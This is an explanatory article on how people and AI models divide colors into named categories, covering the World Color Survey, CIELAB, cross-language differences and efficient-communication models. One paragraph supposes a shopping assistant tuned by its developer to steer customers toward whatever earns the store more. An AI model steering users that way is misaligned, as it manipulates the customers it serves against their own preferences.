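# Do AI Models Draw Concept Boundaries Where People Do? Evidence from Color Naming

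## Color categories, color spaces and the kinds of match at issue

Color naming divides the continuous range of visible colors into a small number of named categories. People can distinguish millions of colors but have only a modest set of everyday words for them, so each word covers a wide range of colors. Languages draw the boundaries between these ranges in different places. Researchers have asked speakers to name standard color samples since the 1950s, and more recently they have begun asking AI models to do the same.

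The Munsell system, a catalog of standard color samples on which most of this research relies, lists one color between green and blue as 7.5BG 6/8, meaning a blue-green hue with a lightness of 6 and a saturation of 8. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* used this color as the midpoint of a series of hues centered on the boundary between "blue" and "green". One English speaker may call it green, another blue, and someone who works with paint may say teal. Speakers of a language with a single everyday word for green and blue do not have to choose between the two. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, reported that most languages in the World Color Survey (WCS), which recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name colors, have such a word.

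An AI model might answer "teal", "cyan" or "blue" for a sample that most English speakers call green. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 957 color samples. The models accurately named the prototypical colors used in earlier studies but did significantly worse on the wider set.

For color, researchers can measure whether AI models draw these borders where people do, because colors have coordinates and the human data already exist. But the question must specify which people. No model can match everyone on 7.5BG 6/8, since English speakers disagree about whether it is green or blue, and many other languages do not distinguish the two.

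### The chip grid

Most of the studies use the same 330 Munsell color chips. According to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*, the set began with 320 colored chips that Eric Lenneberg and John Roberts used in the 1950s, covering 40 equally spaced hues at eight levels of lightness. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay added nine chips running from black through gray to white for their 1969 study of 20 languages, and the World Color Survey (WCS) added one more white, lighter than any chip available before. The set is laid out like a flat map of the world, with hue running along the equator, lightness running from top to bottom, and the ten black, gray and white chips in a separate column at the side.

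Each colored chip has the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness. This maximum varies across the grid, so neighboring chips can differ in saturation as well as in hue or lightness. Because the grid uses only the most saturated colors, it leaves out muted ones, such as a grayish pink or a dusty blue. A model could match people on all 330 chips and still differ from them on muted colors, which include those of most walls and clothes.

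The survey's fieldworkers showed each speaker the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. Berlin and Kay had instead shown each speaker the whole palette at once, covered with clear acetate, and asked them to mark with a grease pencil every chip that a given word could name. The one-at-a-time method is much easier to repeat with a model because it amounts to 330 separate prompts.

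### CIELAB and sRGB

A Munsell label gives a chip's position but does not say how different two chips look. Kay and Regier needed such distances to test whether color words from different languages cluster together, so they converted the chips to CIELAB, a color space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. CIELAB gives each color three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two, a* and b*, run from green to red and from blue to yellow. In the plane of a* and b*, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the center gives the saturation. The difference between two colors is then the ordinary straight-line distance:

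ΔE = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²]

The designers of CIELAB wanted equal distances to look like equal differences. For lightness, they did this with a cube root. For all but very dark colors, L* = 116 × (Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16, where Y is the color's luminance (the light coming from it, weighted by the eye's sensitivity) and Yₙ is the luminance of white. The sample 7.5BG 6/8 has about 30% of the luminance of white but an L* of about 62, so it looks more than half as light as white. A chart in *Better than Lab?*, from the web standards body W3C, illustrates how dark colors bunch together at one end of a plain luminance scale.

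Screens and web pages use a different system, sRGB, which specifies a color by three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the red, green and blue light that the screen should emit. Our blue-green sample is roughly (0, 167, 167). These numbers suit hardware, but equal steps in them do not look equal. Adding 64 to the blue value of pure green, (0, 255, 0), moves the color about 11.5 units in CIELAB, while adding 64 to the green value of pure blue, (0, 0, 255), moves it about 25 units. Part of the reason is that the eye is much more sensitive to the green light than to the blue. Green supplies about 72% of the luminance of a white screen and blue about 7%, so adding a little green to blue brightens it noticeably more than adding a little blue to green.

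A language model without vision has to receive a color as text, often as an sRGB code. An error of a given size in that code may be barely visible in one part of the range and obvious in another, so researchers need to measure a model's error in CIELAB or a similar space. Converting Munsell chips to sRGB can also introduce error, because sRGB covers fewer colors than people can see. The chip 7.5BG 6/8, for example, would require slightly less than zero red light, which no screen can emit, so the code above stands for the nearest displayable color. A person looking at the paper chip and a model reading its code are therefore not responding to exactly the same color.

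CIELAB is an approximation. It is least reliable for blues, where some colors can look visibly more purple than others with the same hue angle, so small differences in distance near the border between green and blue call for some caution.

### Terms, best examples and boundaries

A basic color term is a single, widely shared word for a color that is not a kind of another color. "Crimson" does not qualify, because crimson is a kind of red. English has eleven basic color terms by the usual count: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, orange, pink, purple and gray. Kay and Cook quote a more practical definition from the WCS instructions: "the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker can name any color".

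Some dispute that these terms capture how people talk about color. Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Colour in Translation* that experts have judged that Berlin and Kay's criteria for basic terms don't apply equally well to every language. When they let people name colors freely, they needed 47 names to cover the whole range in American English. The disagreement matters for tests of models because a test that allows only the eleven basic terms forces a model that would have said "teal" to pick green or blue. If the test allows any answer, the researcher has to decide whether "teal" counts as a disagreement with a person who said "green".

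A focal color is the best example of a category. In the WCS, fieldworkers found focal colors by showing each speaker the full palette and asking them to point to the best chip or chips for each basic term. Two people can point to the same chip as the best green and still disagree about where green ends. The category boundary is the region where the most common name changes from one word to another. This change is usually gradual. Along a row of chips from green to blue, for example, the share of English speakers who say "green" falls over several chips.

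Researchers often summarize a group's answers in a mode map, a chart that marks each chip with the name most speakers gave it. For a model, repeated responses take the place of speakers. Mode maps hide how strong the agreement is. If 13 of 24 speakers call a chip "green" and 11 call it "blue", the map shows green, as it would if all 24 had said "green". Joe and Gooyabadi (2021), in *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, supplement the mode map with a boundary heatmap, which gives each chip a probability of lying on a boundary. The heatmap can reveal a difference between two groups with nearly identical mode maps when one group agrees firmly on a border and the other is split over it.

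### Three kinds of match

People use "alignment" for several relations between a model and humans, three of which are easy to confuse in the case of color.

The simplest kind of match is naming agreement, where the model gives colors the same names as a specified population does. If most speakers call the chip 7.5BG 6/8 "green" and the model usually does too, they agree on that chip. Testing this requires colors as well as words. English "blue" corresponds to two basic terms in Greek, *galazio* for light blue and *ble* for dark blue, so a model could give a correct dictionary translation of "blue" and still pick the wrong Greek word for a particular blue shirt. When Mylonas and colleagues tested a large language model on translating color names, they scored the words and the colors separately and found a marked disconnect between the two.

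Representational alignment is the degree to which the similarities among items inside a model match the similarities people perceive among them. For example, people might judge our blue-green chip, halfway between a clear green and a clear blue, to be equally different from both. If the model's internal states for the three chips show the same pattern of distances, the model and the people are representationally aligned on these chips. The model may still call the blue-green chip "blue" where the people call it "green", because it draws the boundary between green and blue in a different place.

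Conversely, a lookup table could store "green" for the clear green and the blue-green, and "blue" for the clear blue. It would reproduce those people's answers perfectly without representing that the blue-green is closer to the clear blue than the clear green is.

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, explain why one kind of match can occur without the other. They treat behavior as the result of a representation and a mapping from that representation to an output. Two systems with different representations and different mappings can produce identical outputs, just as two sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order by different steps. If the outputs differ, the representations, the mappings or both must differ. A difference in color names alone therefore cannot show that a model "sees" colors differently from people. Likewise,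 speakers of English and of a language with one word for green and blue could perceive the chips in much the same way but divide them into different categories.

Their framework breaks any such comparison into five components, each of which the researcher has to choose. For color, the choices might look like this:

| Component | Comparing names | Comparing internal similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The 330 chips | The 330 chips |
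| Systems | A named population and a model | A named population and a model |
| Measurements | The names each gives to each chip | People's similarity ratings and the model's internal activity |
| Embeddings | For each chip, the share of answers that go to each name | A table of distances between all pairs of chips |
| Alignment function | A score for how closely the two sets of shares agree | A correlation between the two tables |

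The researcher converts the measurements into embeddings so that they can be compared, and the alignment function reduces the comparison to a single number. The 330 chips form 54,285 pairs, so collecting human similarity ratings for every pair takes much more work than collecting a list of names. Muttenthaler and colleagues also distinguish three objectives: measuring the alignment between two systems, bridging them by bringing their representations into a shared space, and increasing their alignment by changing at least one of them. Asking whether a model's color boundaries match people's falls under measuring.

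The choice of data can greatly change the result. A researcher who tested only focal colors would probably find high agreement and learn very little about boundaries, because the disagreements are concentrated between focal colors. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend varied data for this reason. They also recommend presenting the items to both systems as similarly as possible, which is hard when people look at paper chips and a language model receives a color code.

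Value alignment, the third kind of match, is about preferences and goals. A shopping assistant might sort colors exactly as its customers do and still steer them from green curtains to blue ones because its developer tuned it to favor whatever earns the store more. Another assistant might have the customer's satisfaction as its only objective but respond to a request for green curtains with ones the customer calls blue, because its color categories differ from the customer's. A high score on color naming is therefore no evidence about a model's values. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe value alignment as notoriously difficult to define and measure, and they warn that good behavior in a limited test does not establish that a model will stay aligned elsewhere.

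Boundaries still matter for alignment in the broader sense of getting a system to do what a person asked. A model follows an instruction using its own extension of a word, meaning the set of things to which it applies the word, and this differs from the speaker's if their boundaries differ. Someone who searches a store for "green curtains" will miss the blue-green pair they would have liked best if the search model classifies that pair as blue. The shopper can at least look through the blue curtains too. A blind person who asks a model to describe a shirt, hears "blue", and wears it to an event where everyone was supposed to wear green has no easy way to notice the error. Making the model more eager to help would not fix either case, because the model would still apply the color words differently from the person. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite research in which mismatched word meanings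 also predicted failures of communication between people.

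## How people's color boundaries differ between and within languages

Most of the evidence on how languages divide color comes from two surveys led by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay. In 1969 they published color names from speakers of 20 languages and concluded that all languages draw their basic color terms from the same eleven categories and add those terms in a partly fixed order. The second survey, the World Color Survey (WCS), tested those conclusions on 110 unwritten languages, with fieldwork from 1976 to 1980.

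Berlin and Kay's 1969 study had serious weaknesses. According to Kay and Regier, 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, the researchers tested only one speaker of most of them, every speaker also knew English, and the interviews took place in the San Francisco Bay area. If a Thai speaker and a Hungarian speaker agreed on where red ends, they might both have learned that from English. Berlin and Kay also looked for clusters of similar categories by eye, and people sometimes see clusters in random points. The anthropologist John Lucy, whom Kay and Cook quote, objected that under this method the investigator decides which color a category counts as.

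The WCS avoided most of these problems. Linguist-missionaries from SIL International collected the names in the speakers' own communities, across 45 language families, and looked for monolingual speakers. But the fieldworkers aimed for 25 speakers per language, and in three languages they reached only six. They had to work out from the answers which terms were basic, and they had uneven success in getting people to give short names. Joe and Gooyabadi left four of the languages out of their analysis because of problems with data collection and transcription. *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework* (2020) adds that the instructions were complex and that the chips vary in saturation as well as hue, which probably affected people's choice of best examples.

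The color words people give a fieldworker who shows them color chips may not be words they use with each other. In *Red is a verb*, a fieldworker recalls that a survey of Chumburung, a language of Ghana, produced many new color terms, some of which bothered the fieldworkers for years. One young man translated "orange" with the word for the fruit, although oranges in Ghana never ripen beyond a greenish yellow.

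### What languages have in common

In Berlin and Kay's proposed order, a language with two basic color terms has one for white, red and yellow and another for black, green and blue. White then separates from the warm colors. Next, some languages separate red from yellow, while others separate black from green and blue. Green and blue get separate words only after that. Brown follows, and purple, pink, orange and gray come last. Later revisions added more routes, including some with a single term for yellow and green, but kept the main outline. A 2016 paper by Hannah Haynie applied an evolutionary analysis to color terms and found broad support for the theory. Under this order, a language that doesn't separate red from yellow probably doesn't separate green from blue either, but a language that doesn't separate green from blue may still separate red from yellow.

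To test whether categories really do cluster across languages, Kay and Regier reduced each color term to a single point, its centroid. For each speaker, they averaged the CIELAB positions of all the chips with that name. They then averaged over speakers and moved the result to the most similar chip. For every term c in a language l, they found the closest term c* in each other language l*, and added up the distances:

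D = Σ₍l,l*₎ Σ₍c in l₎ min₍c* in l*₎ distance(c, c*)

A low D means that the color categories of different languages fall in similar parts of color space. To find out how low D would be by chance, Kay and Regier rotated all of each language's points around the hue circle by the same random angle, chosen separately for each language. This preserves the spacing of categories within a language but removes any alignment between languages. All 1,000 datasets they generated this way had a higher D than the real data.

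The color terms of real languages cluster more than chance would produce, but not very tightly. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013) report in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* that the rotated sets, which represent chance, were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as the real languages. This figure probably understates how much languages agree on hue, because it includes the terms for black, white and gray, which rotation hardly moves.

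Kay and Regier tested the centers of categories, but two languages could share centers and still differ in their boundaries. For evidence on boundaries, Kay and Cook cite a 2006 study in which Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown grouped the naming patterns of individual WCS speakers. Many of the languages had fewer boundaries than English, but they tended strongly to put the ones they had in the same places.

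Languages differ less in the best examples of their color terms than in the centers of their color categories. *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories* (Regier, Kay and Cook, 2005) counted how often speakers in the World Color Survey (WCS) chose each chip as the best example of a term. They chose the lightest white most often (2,048 times), followed by the darkest black (1,988). Among the colored chips, choices peaked near the best examples of English yellow (752), red (668), green (351) and blue (253). The paper also compared the WCS languages with those in Berlin and Kay's 1969 study and found that the total distance between best examples was about 12% smaller than the total distance between category centers.

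Regier and colleagues also tried to predict boundaries from focal colors. In their model, each focal color is the center of a bell-shaped distribution in CIELAB color space, and each chip takes the name of the distribution that is highest there. They fitted the model to Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five color terms, and it labeled 90% of the chips correctly. When they replaced the Berinmo focal colors with the most popular ones in the World Color Survey, some only a single chip away, accuracy fell to 84%. Small differences in focal colors may therefore account for some differences in boundaries. However, the model had an adjustable width for each of the five terms, so a good fit to one language is fairly weak evidence, as they acknowledge.

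Color categories also tend to be convex, meaning that if two colors belong to a category, so do the colors between them. Kay and Cook credit this finding to a 2009 analysis of the WCS by Gerhard Jäger. A word that covered light blue and dark blue but not the blues in between would not be convex. Convexity still allows many different borders. The border between green and blue, for example, could move several chips in either direction and both categories could remain convex. An AI model could therefore have convex color categories and still disagree with people about many chips.

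### Languages with different boundaries

According to Kay and Regier, almost all WCS languages lack separate terms for pink and orange, and group pink with red and orange with yellow. Most also have a single word for green and blue, which linguists often call a "grue" term. This probably explains why many WCS speakers' category centers lie between English green and English blue.

Researchers disagree about why some languages separate blue from green. *Environment and culture shape both the colour lexicon and the genetics* found that a language is more likely to have a separate word for blue if it has many speakers, or if they live far from the equator or near large lakes. It attributes the effect of latitude to ultraviolet light, which browns the lens of the eye over a lifetime and might make blue harder to tell from green. *Sunlight exposure cannot explain “grue” languages* replies that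 normal browning is unlikely to affect color perception enough to change naming. It also cites languages that acquired separate words for green and blue without any known drop in sunlight.

Berinmo also has a grue term. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes this category as covering most of English green and blue, and another as covering parts of yellow, orange and green. Berinmo therefore has a boundary inside what English speakers call green, which made it a favorite counterexample to universal color categories. But Regier and colleagues found that Yaminahua, a language of Peru, and several other WCS languages have much the same boundaries. The best example of the Berinmo grue term is also one chip away from the WCS peak for green, even though the category extends as far as blue-purple. Kay and Cook accept that a small number of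 other languages do break the universal tendencies.

Russian has no general word for blue, so its speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue) whenever they name a blue object, while English speakers can call both blue. Greek, Italian, Turkish and Japanese also have two blues. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues asked Russian speakers to sort 20 blues, numbered from light to dark, into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and asked English speakers to sort the same blues into light and dark. The two groups drew nearly the same boundary, on average at 8.7 for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers.

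Even so, the Russian boundary can shift. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, found that the change from *siniy* to *goluboy* was somewhat sharper than the English change from dark to light blue. But when they showed Russian speakers light blues more often than dark ones, the boundary moved toward the lighter shades. The boundary between *goluboy* and green didn't move under the same treatment. Comparing a model's boundary with a human one therefore requires knowing which other colors the people saw, at least where the boundary depends on lightness.

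Some languages may not have a complete set of color categories. *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* uses Yélî Dnye, another language of Papua New Guinea, to argue against the assumption that every language treats color as a single domain and names all of it. Wierzbicka (2008) goes further in *Why there are no ‘colour universals’ in language and thought*, pointing out that many languages have no word for "color", so their speakers cannot ask what color something is. If she is right, a survey that asks these speakers to name each of 330 chips gives them a task they don't otherwise do in their language, and a full mode map of their answers is partly a product of the survey.

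### Variation among speakers of the same language

A mode map gives each language one set of boundaries, but speakers of the same language often draw different ones. Lindsey and Brown (2014), in *The color lexicon of American English*, asked 51 American English speakers to name the 330 WCS chips freely and collected 122 different single-word terms. *Categorical colour geometry* puts an English speaker's ordinary vocabulary at only about 30 color names, and estimates that English names mark out only about 50 distinct regions of color space because many names overlap.

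The same 51 people also named colors using only the eleven basic terms. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* compared both sets of answers with names it collected from English speakers online. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, agreement between the two groups was 0.73 with a fixed list of terms and 0.75 with free naming. The online participants' screens and differences between the lists may explain some of the shortfall. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect a score of 1 from a model when two samples of English speakers agree only this well.

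The unwritten languages show similar variety. Lindsey and Brown grouped individual WCS speakers by how they divided the chips and found a few patterns, which they called motifs, that recur in many unrelated languages. Several motifs usually appeared among speakers of the same language, so a person could divide colors more like someone on another continent than like a neighbor. Speakers of the same language also choose different best examples, or focal colors, for a term. Kay and Cook mention a comparison of languages with terms for red, yellow, green and blue, which found that the average focal colors of the languages differed slightly, while the choices of speakers within a language differed much more. *The color communication game* observes that such variety would seem likely to hinder communication.

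The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are an extreme case. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza speakers named an average of only 11.7 of 23 Munsell tiles. The most common response was "don't know". Excluding that response, each tile received an average of 8.1 different terms. Somali speakers named 88% of the tiles, but their answers also included more than eight terms per tile.

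Yet the Hadza names followed a pattern. In 74% of cases, all the tiles that a Hadza speaker gave the same name fell within one of the categories common in the world's languages. Each speaker had only some of these categories, and different speakers had different ones. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that, as color vocabularies develop, the categories are scattered among individuals before a community settles on shared words. Christoph Witzel, in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, objected that the tiles varied strongly in saturation, which could explain the pattern. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that people named the more saturated tiles more often and agreed more on their names. They replied that saturation cannot explain which tiles shared a name, because most groups of same-named tiles had a narrow range of hues and a wide range of saturations. This seems a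 good answer to the objection about categories, but the levels of agreement do depend on the choice of tiles.

Saturation also had a large effect in a recent experiment at a university in Kazakhstan. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in any language they liked. Of the 975 responses, 694 were in Russian, 218 in English and only 56 in Kazakh. People gave the expected color name in 66% of responses for green shades, 46% for red and 39% for yellow. Across all three hues, they did so in 74% of responses for highly saturated samples and 25% for those with low saturation. This drop could not have shown up in the WCS, because its chips leave out muted colors.

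These percentages measure agreement with the researchers' hue label for each shade, not agreement among participants. If everyone had called a dull yellow "brown", it would have scored zero. One yellow of medium saturation and lightness scored only 4%. The green score also depends on how the researchers sorted the words. They counted "lime green" as green but put *salatovyy*, a Russian word for a lettuce-like light green, in its own category, which received 12% of the responses to green shades. Because the researchers pooled the languages, the results don't show whether Kazakh and Russian speakers draw their boundaries in different places.

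### Boundaries that move over time

Nafaanra, a WCS language spoken in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, had a term in 1978 that covered green, blue and dark colors. It now has separate terms for green and blue. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021) compared the old and new data and found that the system had stayed close to the most efficient one possible, which would be unlikely if the categories had simply drifted. Japanese went through a similar change much earlier. Its word *ao* once covered green and blue, and *midori*, now the usual word for green, entered the language sometime after 750.

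*Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) argues that a language's existing color words limit how its color vocabulary can change, independently of any advantage in communication. Two languages with the same number of color terms could then have different boundaries because they started from different vocabularies.

The WCS data are almost half a century old, and no one has repeated the survey for most of its languages. A model that reproduced the 1978 Nafaanra answers exactly would use one word for colors that speakers now divide between two.

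### The universalist and relativist positions

Universalists hold that color categories form around a few focal colors that stand out to all people, and that languages differ mainly in which of these they name separately. Relativists hold that each language sets its boundaries by convention. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff, who studied Berinmo, took the relativist side in 2000. According to Regier and colleagues, the three held that the main constraint on a category is that it must include any colors that lie between its members, and that its best example is just the middle of the region the language has marked off.

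Jäger's finding of convexity fits both positions, since the relativists accept that constraint too. The focal colors are more informative. If best examples were only the middles of categories, they would vary between languages as much as the middles do, but they vary less. The clustering of categories also counts against the idea that languages can put boundaries anywhere. But the chips are unevenly saturated, which weakens the focal evidence. If people everywhere tend to pick the most vivid red on the chart, their choices will cluster partly because of how the Munsell company made the chart.

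Kay and Cook conclude that the weight of the evidence favors universal statistical constraints. Kay is not neutral in this debate, but Lindsey and Brown reached a similar conclusion from individual speakers with a different method. The constraints are only tendencies, so they are compatible with the findings on Berinmo and Russian and with the variety among English speakers. Baronchelli and colleagues show in a simulation how universal tendencies and this variation could coexist. A weak perceptual bias that everyone shares makes languages similar on average, while accidents of history can move a particular language far from the usual pattern. Many researchers now hold a view of this kind. It implies that no AI model can match everyone's boundaries, but that a model could plausibly violate patterns common among people.

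### Whether color names affect perception

Relativists have also argued that a language's boundaries change how its speakers see colors. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reviews memory experiments in which people saw a color briefly and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the two colors fell on opposite sides of an English boundary, and Berinmo speakers did better across Berinmo boundaries. Critics such as Steven Pinker replied that people may remember the word along with the color, so that someone who thought "green" can rule out the blue sample without seeing it any differently.

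Winawer and colleagues designed their Russian experiment to answer this objection. They showed people three blue squares, one above two, and asked which of the lower squares matched the upper one. All three squares stayed on the screen until the person answered, so the task required very little memory. When the colors were similar, Russian speakers took an average of 1,164 milliseconds if the two lower squares had different Russian names, and 1,288 if they had the same name. This 124-millisecond advantage disappeared when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. English speakers showed no such advantage. The results suggest that Russian speakers were using the words *siniy* and *goluboy* as they compared the squares, and that rehearsing digits kept them from doing so.

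In the condition where Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster across the boundary than within a category, they also made more mistakes, answering correctly 87% of the time across the boundary and 93% within a category. Winawer and colleagues concluded from further analyses that a trade of accuracy for speed could not explain their results.

Martinovic and colleagues repeated the task in two experiments with more trials per pair of colors, and found no speed advantage at the *siniy*–*goluboy* boundary in either. They suspect that the original effect came from the dark blues. In their first experiment, people took longer to tell dark blues apart than light ones, which would raise the average time within categories even if names played no part. The Russian speakers in the 2007 study were also slower overall than the English speakers, which could have magnified the difference. The new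 study was not an exact copy, since its monitor could show only 15 of the original 20 blues and it had no digit-rehearsal condition. Slow responses to dark blues also don't easily explain why, in 2007, rehearsing digits removed the advantage but remembering a pattern did not. Still, the basic effect did not appear with more data, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

Work by Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner, which Martinovic and colleagues summarize, helps explain why results differ so much. They calibrated their colors by the smallest difference people could detect, instead of by distances in a standard color space. They found that people were no better at detecting tiny differences at category boundaries than elsewhere. When differences were plainly visible, people sometimes responded faster across a boundary, but not at every boundary. In one experiment, untrained participants,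 who took around 800 milliseconds to answer, showed this effect consistently, but trained participants, who took 500 to 600 milliseconds, did not. One explanation is that people who have time to think about a comparison pay attention to the color names, while practiced people respond directly to the colors.

The best-known claim of this kind concerns the Himba of Namibia. A 2011 BBC documentary showed Himba people struggling to find a blue square among green ones but easily spotting a slightly different green. Language Log's *It's not easy seeing green* reports that a search found no publication describing that experiment. In *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (2025), Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues asked Himba and British participants to find one different hue among 12 otherwise similar ones. By then the Himba language, which once had a single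 term for green and blue, had acquired separate words for them. Each group showed an effect at its own language's color boundaries. Wakui and colleagues suggest that this effect depends on the task, and that people use categories by default when they judge clearly visible differences. This agrees with Witzel and Gegenfurtner's finding that color categories don't affect the smallest differences people can detect.

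## Efficient communication as a model of where boundaries fall

Color categories may be similar across languages, though not identical, because speakers everywhere face the same problem. They want words that tell a listener roughly which color they mean, but they don't want to learn hundreds of them. If a language had one word for all colors, people would have almost nothing to learn but couldn't tell a listener which color they meant. A separate word for each of the 330 chips would be very precise, but few people would learn them all. According to the efficient-communication theory, real languages lie between these extremes, and their boundaries fall where they make a small vocabulary especially informative.

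The theory allows many sets of boundaries rather than a single best one, so researchers still have to choose which human population to compare an AI model with.

### The well-formedness score

In the 1990s, Kimberly Jameson and Roy D'Andrade suggested that universal patterns in color naming come from two things together: the uneven shape of color space and a preference for informative names. Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal turned this suggestion into a formula in 2007. As *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* explains, they first gave each pair of chips a similarity that depends on the distance between them in CIELAB:

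sim(x, y) = exp(−0.001 × dist(x, y)²)

Identical chips have a similarity of 1. At a distance of 10 units the similarity is 0.90, and at 50 units it is 0.08. The well-formedness score W of a naming system then adds up two sums:

W = Σ₍same name₎ sim(x, y) + Σ₍different names₎ [1 − sim(x, y)]

A system scores well if its categories contain similar colors and its boundaries separate dissimilar ones. Two chips 10 units apart add 0.90 to the score if they share a name and only 0.10 if they don't. Two chips 50 units apart add 0.08 if they share a name and 0.92 if they don't. At about 26 units, both options add the same amount.

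Regier, Kay and Khetarpal could not try every way of sorting 330 chips into even three categories, so they searched by computer. Their program sorted the chips at random, then took them one at a time and moved each to whichever category raised the score the most, until no move raised it. They repeated this from 20 random starts and kept the best result. For three, four, five and six categories, the best systems closely resembled those of languages in the World Color Survey (WCS). The six-category system had categories for white, black, red, yellow, green and blue, although the program had no data on color words.

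These results depend on the uneven shape of color space. In CIELAB, the most saturated reds and yellows stick out from the rest, while the greens and blues lie closer to gray, so some boundary positions score better than others. If the chips formed a perfect sphere, compact categories would still score better, but their position around the hue circle would not matter.

### The rotation test

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal also checked whether real languages score well. They took a language's mode map, shifted it sideways along the chip grid by one or more of the 40 hue columns, and recalculated W. The black, gray and white chips stayed in place. This gave each language 39 alternatives with the same number of categories and the same pattern on the grid, but with boundaries at different hues. The great majority of the languages they examined scored highest when unrotated, which would not be expected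 if boundaries were arbitrary conventions.

*Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* repeated the test for the 15 WCS languages with six color terms, and 13 scored highest in their real position. Another, Buglere, spoken in Panama, scored highest one column away from its real position.

The score works much less well for systems with eleven categories, the number in English and most other languages of industrialized societies. The highest-scoring eleven-category system that the same paper found has no category for red. It divides the colors French speakers call *rouge* between a dark purple and an orange, and it has separate categories for cyan and teal, which French includes in green or blue. Ten rotations of the French system score higher than French. French also scores lower than 841 of 1,000 systems made by choosing eleven random points in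 CIELAB and assigning each chip to the nearest one. The six-term languages score higher than an average of about 654 of 1,000 random six-category systems.

The paper suggests that other influences, such as contact between language communities or common ancestry, become more important as vocabularies grow. This is a serious limitation for tests of AI models, because most of those tests use languages with large color vocabularies.

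The rotation test also has a weakness, because a shift along the Munsell hue columns is not a simple rotation in CIELAB. *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity* (Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) avoided the test for this reason. A category that is compact in its real position can become stretched in another, so a rotated system differs from the original in the shapes of its categories as well as their hues. The test still shows that real languages fit color space better than their rotations do.

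### The Information Bottleneck model

The well-formedness score is computed from a mode map, so it doesn't reflect how strongly speakers agree on a chip's name. It also can't predict how many words a language should have, because the researcher fixes that number in advance. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) proposed a model that avoids both problems in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. The Information Bottleneck (IB), which Naftali Tishby and others described in a 1999 paper, is a general method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant.

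The model describes a speaker who has a color in mind and a listener who hears only a word. The speaker's idea of the color is slightly blurred. If the color is our blue-green chip, 7.5BG 6/8, the speaker's belief m is strongest at that chip but gives some probability to the chips around it. For a chip c, the belief has a bell shape in CIELAB:

m(u) ∝ exp(−dist(u, c)² / 2σ²)

Here u is any chip that might be the actual color, and σ controls how far the blur extends. Zaslavsky and colleagues set σ to a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart.

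The speaker then chooses a word w with probability q(w|m), the naming distribution. For a real language, q(w|m) is the share of speakers who called the chip w. If 13 of 24 speakers call a chip "green", then q("green"|m) is 13/24 for that chip. The model therefore includes disagreement among speakers, which a mode map leaves out.

The listener knows how speakers use the word and works backward from it. The best possible reconstruction is an average of all the beliefs that could have led to the word, each weighted by how likely it is given that word:

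m̂(u) = Σₘ m(u) q(m|w)

To calculate q(m|w), we also need to know how often speakers have each color in mind. This is the communicative need, p(m).

Two quantities describe how good the system is. Complexity is the number of bits that the words carry about what the speaker has in mind:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

Here q(w) is how often speakers use the word overall. Two words with a sharp boundary, each used half the time, have a complexity of 1 bit, and four equally common words with sharp boundaries have a complexity of 2 bits. If speakers picked words at random regardless of the color, the complexity would be 0, however many words they had. Complexity therefore measures how finely people distinguish colors when they speak, which isn't quite the same as how hard a vocabulary is to learn.

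Accuracy is the number of bits that the words give the listener about the actual color:

I(W;U) = Σ q(w) q(u|w) log₂ [q(u|w) / p(u)]

Here q(u|w) is the listener's reconstruction, and p(u) is what the listener would have guessed without hearing a word. Accuracy is highest when the reconstruction is, on average, as close as possible to the speaker's belief.

An efficient system has high accuracy for its complexity. To find one, the model looks for the naming distribution that minimizes

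F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The number β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth relative to a bit of complexity. The words carry information about the actual color only through the speaker's belief, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. If β is 1 or less, distinguishing colors never adds enough accuracy to outweigh the added complexity, and the best system is a single word for everything. As β grows without limit, the best system approaches one word per chip.

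The best systems for all values of β form a curve, which gives the highest possible accuracy at each level of complexity. To calculate a language's efficiency loss, Zaslavsky and colleagues find the value of β at which the language comes closest to the best possible F, then divide the remaining gap by β. A language with a loss of 0 would lie on the curve.

### An example with four chips

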